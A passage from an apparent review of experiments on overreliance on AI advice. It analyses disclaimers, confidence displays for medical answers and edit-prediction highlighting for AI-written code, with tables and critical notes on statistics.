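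The implicit answer did the most harm on the jars. More than half of the people who could have improved their estimate by following the advice did not move even halfway towards it. The paper reports this increase over the control group as non-significant, with a p-value of 0.17, which looks like a misprint given how large the increase is. When any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, the increase is smaller but clearly significant, with 33% not following better advice, compared with 9% of the control group. Bo and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought the missing calculation worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account predicts. On the logic questions, by contrast, people could usually see which option the argument supported just by reading it.

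### Did the disclaimer help?

Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions generally reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate, with the exception of the disclaimer on the logic questions. Their summary measure divides the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer, a significant difference (p = 0.04).

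This is weak evidence. The paper tests the ratio for each of three interventions, once on the logic questions and at three levels of reliance on the jars. Only this one of the twelve tests was significant, and one result at this level could easily appear by chance among that many. People followed wrong advice 12 points less often and right advice 5 points more often, but neither change clearly reached significance. The ratio can also be high when people mostly ignore the AI. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 2.0, better than any group in the experiment, but loses nearly everything the AI could contribute.

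The disclaimer also had no obvious way to help people tell right advice from wrong, because it appeared under both and made neither easier to check. On logic questions, it may have prompted some people to reread the argument, which can reveal a flaw. On the jars, where people had no good way to verify an estimate, the disclaimer seemed to reduce overreliance but also to increase underreliance. In Tao and colleagues' writing experiment, a general notice about AI mistakes did not stop students from accepting many of the flawed suggestions.

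Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to people who go straight to a chatbot, because even the control group gave provisional answers first. A disclaimer might help such people more, because they have not yet thought about the question, or less, because they have no answer of their own to return to. The experiment also used only two logic questions and two jars, so the particular flaws in the prepared advice could have affected the results considerably.

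### More confident after a wrong decision

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. On the logic questions, across all groups, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right decision. Highlighting was the only condition in which this difference was significant on its own. The result suggests that participants couldn't sense when the advice was misleading them. Designers therefore can't rely on people to ask for a second opinion after this kind of mistake, because they may feel surer than before.

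Two results were more encouraging, though each appeared in only one of the two tasks. Among people who followed the model on the logic questions, those with the disclaimer gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice. In the jars task, people with an implicit answer gained more confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones. This difference disappeared among those who had followed the advice, so it may come from people who ignored good advice and suspected that they should have done the calculation.

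The implicit answer also took the most time. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on the question alone, and for the jars this ratio was nearly twice as high with the implicit answer as in the control group. Highlighting took significantly longer than the control, while the disclaimer added little time. All three groups rated the advice as less helpful than the control group did, although every average was on the positive side of the seven-point scale. People who saw highlighting also found the advice less accurate and said it gave them less confidence.

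The disclaimer was the least demanding of the three interventions, but it may lose its effect soonest. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, and think the disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. They suggest showing it only where the model is especially likely to be wrong.

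## Showing confidence in medical answers

Unlike a disclaimer, which is the same for every answer, a confidence display varies between answers, so it could direct people's attention to those most likely to be wrong. One group in the meal experiment saw such a display, but the experiment was too small to judge its effect separately. Larger experiments have since tested showing confidence through numbers, hedging phrases and coloured words. Several of these experiments used medical questions that ordinary people can't answer from memory.

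### Numbers, then words

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made a provisional prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, worded as a frequency, such as being right for 8 out of 10 similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

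People who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often, mainly when confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it chose the AI about equally often at every confidence level. Showing confidence therefore made people's trust depend on the score, as intended, but final accuracy did not improve. When the AI was confident, people had usually made the same prediction already. A low score helps only if people can predict better than the AI, but the cases where it was unsure were hard for them too, and their own predictions were no better.

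Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested words instead of numbers, because people often find words more intuitive. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half the answers opened with a phrase of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw the AI's answers without such phrases.

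| | AI, no doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

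When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately without taking longer, but they were also less willing to use it. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness did not change significantly.

The researchers had placed the phrases at random, so a phrase gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The phrases seem to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers with a phrase and 23% of those without. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 52% with a phrase and 44% without. When the AI was right, the phrase lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. With impersonal doubt, accuracy rose from 33% to 48% on wrong answers and fell from 95% to 83% on right ones.

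These last figures come from an exploratory analysis. If they hold, adding a first-person phrase reduces total errors when the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time, and an impersonal phrase does so above about 43%. The AI was wrong half of the time in the experiment, which favors any extra caution. People without AI searched the web for almost every question and were faster and more accurate than people who saw the AI's plain answers.

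Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer to a trivia question 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's".

All the reported rates are multiples of 4%, so each is probably based on about 25 responses, and the exact order of phrases with similar rates is uncertain.

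### Three displays for the same answers

Kim and colleagues attached one signal to a whole answer. But an answer from a language model can contain several claims, and the model may be surer of some than of others. Villavicencio and colleagues asked whether it helps to show where in the answer the doubt lies. They adapted Kim and colleagues' design and randomly assigned 192 US adults, most of them with a university degree and none in a medical job, to four groups of 48. All four groups saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o mini, with links to sources and a search box beside them. One group saw no confidence information, and each of the others saw a different display:

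- **Whole answer.** The researchers prompted the model to give its uncertainty as a percentage along with the answer. A red bar under the text showed the number.
- **Reasoning steps.** The model divided its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it, then gave an uncertainty for each. A published method combined and adjusted these numbers, and the interface drew the result as a diagram of connected boxes.
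- **Words.** The interface computed an uncertainty for each word from the generation probabilities of its tokens and coloured the uncertain words red. People could change the threshold for colouring and point at a word to see its number.

Each word's uncertainty is calculated as in the bridge example, using 1 − exp(average log probability). The averaging can hide doubt about a single token. Suppose the model writes "rhinosinusitis" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98. Their natural logarithms average −0.273, and exp(−0.273) is 0.76, so the word gets an uncertainty of 24%, even though the first token had a probability of only 0.50.

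With the threshold at 25%, this word would stay uncoloured, although the model gave its first token a probability of only 50%. That token determined which disease the model named. The remaining tokens mostly complete the spelling, so they are easy to predict, and including them in the average lowers the word's uncertainty score. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give the whole word a probability of 44% and an uncertainty of 56%.

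The displays differ in more than their level of detail. Two use numbers that the model generates as text, and one uses generation probabilities. They also look very different, since one is a bar, one is a diagram and one is coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, because each level of detail needs its own method in practice. But the experiment therefore compares three complete designs and cannot isolate the effect of detail.

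### More agreement, fewer checks, no better answers

In the following table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without a display.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| AI wrong: person followed it | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| AI right: person did not follow it | 17.3% | 23.4% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
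| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a source link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8%* | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7%* | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

These values come from the paper's text, and its table of results for right and wrong AI answers gives slightly different ones. In the table, people followed wrong answers 47.2% of the time without a display and 58.3% with coloured words, so overreliance rose by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 in the text. The text is also inconsistent about link clicks. It gives an average of 31.8% for the reasoning-step group, but 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones. The direction of these effects is therefore more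 certain than their size.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People followed right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, both with the colours and without any display, so the colours did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

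With half of the AI's answers wrong, the extra wrong answers people accepted cancelled out the extra right ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that is wrong on 10% of questions, coloured words would let through about 0.6 more AI errors per 100 questions but prevent about 5.3 rejections of right answers. Total errors would fall because people would be trusting a mostly accurate AI more. People did worse with the whole-answer score than with no display on both right and wrong answers, so the score would add errors at any AI error rate, though these differences could be due to chance.

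The result for coloured words is also less certain than the one for reasoning steps. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, so one or two of the comparisons would probably reach significance by chance. The higher agreement with coloured words is a single result and could be one of these. In the reasoning-step group, by contrast, link clicks and searches both fell, and people reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% against 67.5%). In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, coloured words instead reduced overreliance on the AI for logic questions, but those participants had given provisional answers first and could check the argument by reading it closely.

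In their comments, people were mostly positive about the whole-answer score and the reasoning steps. One wrote that at around 50% uncertainty they "had to really dig" to check the answer. Some people used the coloured words as a guide to what needed checking, while others found that they were distracting and made the text harder to read. Several participants did not understand where the uncertainty figures came from, and some noticed that the figures did not always match the quality of the answers. Participants' final ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

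### How a display of doubt can increase acceptance

Agreement may have been higher because colouring some words makes the others look verified. An uncoloured word is only one that the model gave a high probability, but a reader who sees three red words in a long answer may assume that the rest has been checked.

One of the wrong answers shows how misleading this can be. GPT-4o mini was asked whether the US approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before approving it for chronic rhinosinusitis, a disease of the sinuses. It did, but the model answered that the asthma approval came after. The next five sentences of the answer explain why regulators would have dealt with the sinus disease first. A model predicts each word from the text before it, so once it has written "after", an explanation that fits that word becomes easy to predict. A display could therefore colour "after" bright red and still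 leave most of the invented explanation uncoloured.

The experiment doesn't test this account directly, because nobody asked participants how they interpreted the uncoloured words. Kim and colleagues' results offer an indirect check, since half of the answers shown to their two doubt groups had no phrase of doubt. If people take a missing phrase as a sign that an answer is right, these groups should have accepted such answers more often than the group that never saw phrases of doubt, which agreed with 80.9%. The impersonal group agreed with 84.7% and the first-person group with 79.5%, so the results show no consistent sign of this effect.

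Users may also rely on a display instead of checking outside sources. The same model produced the answer, the arguments for and against it in the reasoning-step diagram, and the number on each argument, but the diagram looks like the result of a review. Twelve people in the group shown this diagram checked nothing outside the interface, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One of the twelve said the AI tool had already summarised all the key information.

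This account fits the drop in clicks and searches well. It doesn't explain a rise in acceptance, because agreement in this group didn't change. Accuracy didn't change either. The checks people skipped may not have helped much. Some links were broken or irrelevant, and one participant who described searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

However, some errors were easy to catch from the sources. GPT-4o mini wrongly described spironolactone as approved in the US for treating acne, but one of the sources listed under its answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means prescribed for a purpose the regulator has not approved, so anyone who knew the term could have found the mistake without opening the link.

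### Were the scores too poor to help?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays may have failed to improve accuracy because language models are often overconfident. The uncertainties shown on the screen allow a rough test of this for the whole-answer score. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Pairing each wrong answer with each of these right ones gives 12 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of them. The average confidence over the seven answers was 52%, and 43% of them were right, so the model was only slightly overconfident.

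Someone who knew no medicine could have got the right result on five of the seven questions by rejecting every answer with an uncertainty above 50%. People in this group were right 61.7% of the time across all eight questions, and they followed wrong answers slightly more often than people without a score. Poor uncertainty scores are therefore not a good explanation for this group's results. However, the researchers had chosen questions with a range of uncertainty, so these seven scores are little evidence of how good the model's scores are in general.

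People may not have known how to interpret the number. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty of 87% means that the opposite answer is much more likely, but a reader could take it as a general warning. The text above the bar also gave firm arguments for the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues instead expressed doubt in the opening words. Their phrases improved accuracy even though they were placed at random, while this fairly informative number did not. The two experiments used different answers and recruited people in different ways, so the placement of the doubt may not explain the difference in results. Participants in the later experiment were also more sceptical from the start, agreeing with 67% of the AI's answers without any display, compared with 81% in the earlier one.

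The scores on the coloured words came from generation probabilities, so this test does not cover them. Such probabilities can be a weak guide to medical errors. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured how evenly four models spread their probabilities when answering multiple-choice questions. The measure's *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On health questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 across the models, and all four were overconfident when they were most certain.

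A model's stated confidence can be an even weaker guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o's stated percentage predicted correctness on short factual questions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.74 for a calibrated score based on its probabilities. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.51 and 0.66. Gemma's stated percentage was much better at predicting whether the model would decline to answer (0.77). This suggests that stated confidence reflects how willing the model is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is true.

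### What overconfident scores do to people

Poor calibration harms people's decisions, even if it doesn't explain the whole-answer result. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) by changing only the confidence people saw. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, received advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

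The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence was well calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People adopted wrong advice at a rate of 28% with well-calibrated confidence and 41% with overconfidence. Only 26% of people in the overconfident group noticed the overconfidence, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

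In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during the practice tasks. This time, 74% of the group using the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The group followed wrong advice less often, but also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of the correct ones, so the overall result did not significantly improve. It seems hard for people to discount an AI's stated confidence by the right amount, even when they know it is too high.

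High confidence scores can also make people more confident in their own answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 participants in which some saw only a language model's answer and others also saw its confidence. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 69.0% and 69.9%, but people's average confidence in their own answers was 77.7% in the first group and 84.5% in the second. In the medical experiment, however, the whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers. A likely reason is that it often showed high uncertainty.

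### When the AI is confidently wrong

Even if people respond perfectly to a warning, they get none for an error that the model is confident about. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the display marks as doubtful, a₁ the share of marked errors that people accept and a₂ the share of unmarked errors that they accept. The overall rate of overreliance is then

a = s·a₁ + (1 − s)·a₂

Suppose an AI gives ten wrong answers. The display marks four of them as low-confidence, and the model's confidence in the other six is high. Without the display, people accept 60% of the ten.

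| | Marked errors accepted (of 4) | Unmarked errors accepted (of 6) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| People catch every marked error and treat the others as before | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| People catch every marked error but accept 90% of the others | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| People accept a quarter of the marked errors and 90% of the others | 1.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

In the best case, the display removes the 40% of accepted errors that it marks. If people take a missing mark as a sign that the answer is safe, most of this benefit disappears. In the last row, more errors get through than without a display, even though people catch three quarters of the marked errors. The table leaves out correct answers, which people would also accept more often when unmarked.

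A lower threshold would mark more errors, but also more correct answers, and people would have more warnings to get used to. It would still miss the errors the model is most confident about. Catching those takes information from outside the model, such as a web search or the title of a source, so a confidence display that discourages people from looking elsewhere removes their best chance of finding them.

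## Highlighting code that is likely to need editing

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking a red word in a medical answer may take a long search. Programmers also repair AI code instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and their repairs show which parts were wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used such repairs to predict which tokens other programmers would change, and highlighted those tokens. It compared this with highlighting tokens that had a low generation probability, which is similar to how words were coloured in the medical answers.

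### Two sets of highlights for the same code

Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each did three short Python tasks. Half had more than five years of Python experience, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. For each task, they all started from the same faulty solution, which OpenAI's Codex model had written in June 2022.

| Task | What the program should do | What was wrong with Codex's version |
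|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number | Decide whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 | Sound overall idea, but many expressions that are not Python, a wrong function name and some unnecessary code |
| Base 7 | Write a whole number in base 7 | An extra "0" in every output |
| Most Common Word | Find the most frequent word in a text, ignoring banned words | One name that Python did not recognise and one misused function |

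Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights based on generation probability, and one with highlights from the edit model. The order was random, as was the pairing of tasks with highlighting conditions. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run the code and a set of *unit tests*, which check whether a program gives the right output for particular inputs.

The generation-probability version highlighted every token that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. To build the edit model, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, with six working on each task. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The edit-model version highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The researchers chose the two thresholds so that both versions highlighted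 nearly the same amount of code, 205 characters for generation probability and 203 for the edit model.

### Why a low probability is a poor sign of an error

Suppose a model is naming a variable that holds a sum, and gives "total" a probability of 0.48 and "result" 0.46. Both names are fine, but either would be highlighted because its probability is below 0.694. A few lines later, the model writes a wrong number with a probability of 0.97, because most similar programs have that number in that place, and the number isn't highlighted. As in the bridge example, the probability reflects the choice of words, while a programmer wants to know what has to change.

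In the experiment, the low-probability highlights often fell where the model had a free choice, such as the start of a new test or loop, a comparison sign or a new variable name. In Most Common Word, they also marked a comment, which has no effect on what the program does.

They also missed obvious errors. Codex's solution to Ugly Number contained the word "end", which closes a block of code in Ruby but means nothing in Python. Codex had probably switched to Ruby early on, which made "end" easy to predict. The edit model marked "end", the wrong function name and the unnecessary code.

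### Deleting the extra zero

In the Base 7 task, a highlight can point to a real error and still lead to an incomplete repair. Base 7 uses the digits 0 to 6, so ten is written 13, meaning one seven and three ones. The following invented program has the same extra zero as Codex's. It converts whole numbers from zero upwards by splitting off the last digit and repeating the process on what remains.

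```
def base7(n):
    if n == 0:
        return "0"
    return base7(n // 7) + str(n % 7)
```

Given 10, the program splits off the 3, then the 1, and reaches 0, where it stops and returns "0", so the result is "013". If the programmer deletes the "0" between the quotation marks, the program returns an empty string when it stops, and 10 correctly becomes "13". Every other positive number is also converted correctly, but an input of 0 now produces nothing. A complete repair would stop one step earlier, at any number below 7, and return that digit.

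In Codex's solution, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", while the edit model marked only the unnecessary "0". Deleting the "0" made the program pass all the unit tests, but it still failed on one unusual input that the tests did not cover.

Three of the nine people with the edit model's highlight submitted a program with this fault, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven without highlights. Those who made the mistake with the edit model took 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with low-probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention overreliance on the highlight as a possible reason they were faster, but call the evidence inconclusive. The groups are tiny, and a programmer who ran out of time before removing the zero could hardly make this mistake,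 so a faster group had more chances to make it.

The edit model could not warn about the edge case. It was based on repairs by six programmers who had unit tests to check their work, and a program that passed the tests looked finished. Even if they had noticed the problem, there would have been no code to highlight, because the error was a missing step.

### What the nine predictions showed

Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered nine hypotheses, meaning they published them before collecting the data. In each, they predicted that the type of highlighting would affect one measure.

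| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 2. Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | No |
| 3. Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | Yes |
| 4. All tokens: left unchanged | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% | No |
| 5. Highlighted tokens: left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% | Yes |
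| 6. Workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | No |
| 7. Usefulness of the AI's code (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.27 | 4.31 | No |
| 8. Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | Yes |
| 9. Average rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | Borderline (p = 0.068) |

People finished faster with the edit model's highlights than with low-probability highlights. They were also about 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). The true difference may be larger, because the ten-minute limit cut off 70% of participants in each of the other two conditions but only 44% with the edit model. Most interventions in earlier sections slowed people down, so even a small time saving is unusual.

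The experiment does not show that fewer errors remained in the final code. People passed more unit tests with the edit model, but the difference could be due to chance. The time limit also makes the test scores hard to interpret, because a program counts as faulty if someone ran out of time while repairing it, even if they might have fixed it with more time. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests, with or without highlights, so the edit model may have helped people finish those two tasks but did not make the finished programs any better by this measure.

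The Ugly Number results were less favourable. Among people who submitted in time, those without highlights passed all the tests, while those with the edit model passed 50% and those with low-probability highlights passed 33%. Each figure comes from only a few people, so this is weak evidence that highlights made anyone stop too early. But the results do show that some people submitted broken code even though highlights marked most of the errors.

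The preference for the edit model was also modest. Thirteen people ranked it first, nine preferred no highlights and eight preferred the low-probability version. Participants seem to have judged the tools mainly by the quality of the code, which depended on the task. One thought the low-probability tool had reasonable code but bad highlights. The edit model's highlights were rated 3.92, which is about neutral, and some people complained that the highlights didn't show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line. Workload depended more on whether people finished in time, at 35.6 for those who did and 53.4 for those who didn't.

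### Whether people stop looking at unmarked code

Several participants said they took unmarked code to be correct. One explained: "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

The record of edits allows a rough check of whether they acted on this assumption. With the edit model, people left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. This looks as if they paid less attention to unmarked code, but the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that without highlights, people left 53.5% of those particular tokens unchanged. The overall rates in the table imply that the edit model marked about 23% of tokens. If *u* is the share of the remaining tokens that people left unchanged without highlights, then

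0.23 × 53.5 + 0.77 × u = 79.3, so u ≈ 87

People therefore edited the unmarked tokens about equally often with and without highlights. The estimate is rough because the mix of tasks differed slightly between the conditions. It also doesn't cover missing code or show whether people read a line before leaving it alone.

In the same comparison, highlights based on the edit model raised the share of marked tokens that programmers edited from 46.5% to 64.7%. Highlights based on generation probabilities raised it only from 23.2% to 26.1%, so programmers did not simply change whatever was highlighted.

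An experiment on code review gives stronger reason for concern. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers looked for problems in short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 faults. Some reviews started from scratch, others from a list of GPT-4 comments attached to particular lines, and a third set from a list that covered every planted fault. The researchers had compiled this last list themselves but told participants that an AI had written it.

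| | From scratch | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults on the initial list | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average length of the review | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence in the review (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted faults, yet developers who started from those comments reported no more of the faults than developers who reviewed the code from scratch. If they had also found half of the remaining 58%, the total would have been 71%. Some of this shortfall is expected because GPT-4 and the developers probably noticed many of the same easy faults. But developers who started from GPT-4's comments also tended to stay on the lines it had commented on, while those working from scratch commented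 on a wider variety of lines. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments narrowed the search, and recommend showing them only after the developer has finished an independent review.

The comments did not save time, and the apparent increase in review time could be due to chance. Reviewers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had reported, but most of the extra ones were minor. Unlike a highlight, a comment describes a problem, and it may occupy the reviewer for longer. The result therefore does not prove that coloured tokens narrow attention in the same way.

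### Predicting faults in code nobody has repaired

The edit model in the first experiment shows what a nearly ideal predictor could do, because the researchers built it from repairs of the same three programs they tested it on. A tool in ordinary use has to highlight code that nobody has repaired yet. Even on these three programs, the model overestimated how often people would edit the marked tokens. At least four of the six original programmers (67%) had edited each marked token, but only 46.5% of people in the main study did so without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the small number of programmers behind the model and perhaps to the time limit.

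They suggest training a general edit model on the changes programmers make to suggestions from tools such as GitHub Copilot. Such records are plentiful, but they include many stylistic changes, such as renamed variables. The records also omit the most dangerous errors. If a mistake looks so plausible that programmers leave it in, the edit model will learn that this code needs no editing.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, identified faulty lines without relying on programmers to notice errors. They ran hidden tests on programs by GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed, more capable models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. They counted the lines changed in the smallest successful repair as faulty. This method can find mistakes that a human reader would miss, but only if the tests reveal them.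 With the unit tests from the Base 7 task, deleting the zero would have counted as a complete repair.

Gros and Devanbu then compared several ways to estimate the probability that a line needs changing. They measured quality with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the line needs changing and 0 if it doesn't. If 20% of lines need changing, giving every line a 20% chance scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The *skill score* is the proportion by which a method reduces this baseline score. A Brier score of 0.128 would mean a skill score of (0.16 − 0.128)/0.16 = 0.2, and perfect predictions would have a skill score of 1.

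The table shows results for lines written by GPT-4o, after the researchers rescaled each method's estimates to match the observed frequencies. AUROC is again the chance that a method ranks a faulty line as more doubtful than a sound one.

| Method | AUROC, all problems | Skill score, all problems | Skill score, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest generation probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
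| Comparison with five other solutions by the same model | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The model's own stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Trained probe, small model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Trained probe, larger model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A *probe* is a small program that learns to recognise faults from the internal values a language model computes as it processes the code. GPT-4o's internal values are not public, so Gros and Devanbu fed the programs it wrote to two Qwen models instead. The probes did best when their training included similar problems, and much worse when they were trained only on other kinds of problem and then tested on tasks from real software projects. In that test, the best method was comparing several solutions, which gives a token 60% confidence if it also appears in three of five other solutions. This method needs no training on repaired code, but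 it can give a token low confidence merely because other solutions use a different variable name.

Generation probabilities did worst over all problems, which supports the result of the highlighting experiment with newer models. However, *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of code completion in which tokens with high uncertainty were wrong significantly more often. An AUROC of 0.61, slightly better than chance, is consistent with such a relationship, but the relationship may be too weak to help a programmer decide where to look.

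Finding the faulty line is much harder than judging whether the whole program works. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes that distinguished working programs from faulty ones with an AUROC of up to 0.90. When a program was known to be faulty, its point of failure was among the three most suspicious lines in up to 81% of cases. Finding faulty lines was substantially harder when working and faulty programs were mixed together.

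This matters for an interface that marks lines in every program. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty and the tool marks three lines in every program. At Klassert's best rate, only about 16 of the 300 marked lines would be a point of failure. If a perfect check first removed the 80 working programs, the tool would mark only 60 lines, including the same 16 faults. Klassert proposes checking the whole program before marking any lines. A real check would also miss some faulty programs and leave their lines unmarked.

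### Highlighting choices that matter

Participants in the first experiment also commented on other designs. They disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find errors, and exact percentages because they took too much effort to interpret. Shading with several levels was more popular. Participants saw little use in a list of alternatives for a single token, because they could type a small correction faster, but they were interested in alternatives for whole lines and in explanations of the uncertainty.

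*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) combines highlights with alternatives and explanations. Its assistant takes the other tokens the model considered at each step and has the model continue the line with each. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, then judges whether the change would be significant, minor or incorrect. The highlights combine this judgement with the first model's uncertainty, so a choice between two ways of protecting passwords is highlighted but a choice between two variable names is not. The programmer can open a highlight to see the alternatives with a short explanation of each.

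Eighteen programmers, most of them students, did two security-related tasks with this assistant and two with an ordinary one based on the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Anaya González and colleagues chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, and did not tell participants to focus on security.

| | Ordinary assistant | HiLDe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of security flaws | 3.89 | 2.67 |
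| Time before accepting a suggestion | 36 s | 76 s |
| Time per task | 396 s | 515 s |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The 31% reduction in flaws and the longer time before acceptance were both statistically significant. The increase in total time was borderline (p = 0.053), and no measure of workload differed significantly. If the number of flaws is per participant over two tasks, HiLDe prevented about 1.2 flaws in four extra minutes, or one flaw for every 3 to 3.5 extra minutes on these error-prone tasks.

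This is better evidence than the edit-model experiment of fewer errors in finished code, but it does not show that the highlights caused the reduction. HiLDe also showed programmers explanations stating outright that one option was less secure than another, so part of the benefit may come from having a second model review the code. HiLDe's effect on trust is also unclear, because the paper describes trust in AI code as significantly higher with HiLDe but gives averages of 3.39 with it and 3.72 without.

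One security flaw involved a program that had to make sure a file was inside a permitted folder. Participants using HiLDe often picked an alternative that blocked one way around the restriction but still allowed another, a link inside the folder that points to a file elsewhere. None of them chose the function that would have blocked both. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed the flaw completely, after consulting outside documentation. As with the extra zero in Base 7, people who followed the interface to a real problem could fix only part of it and think they had finished.

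### Reviewing code written by agents

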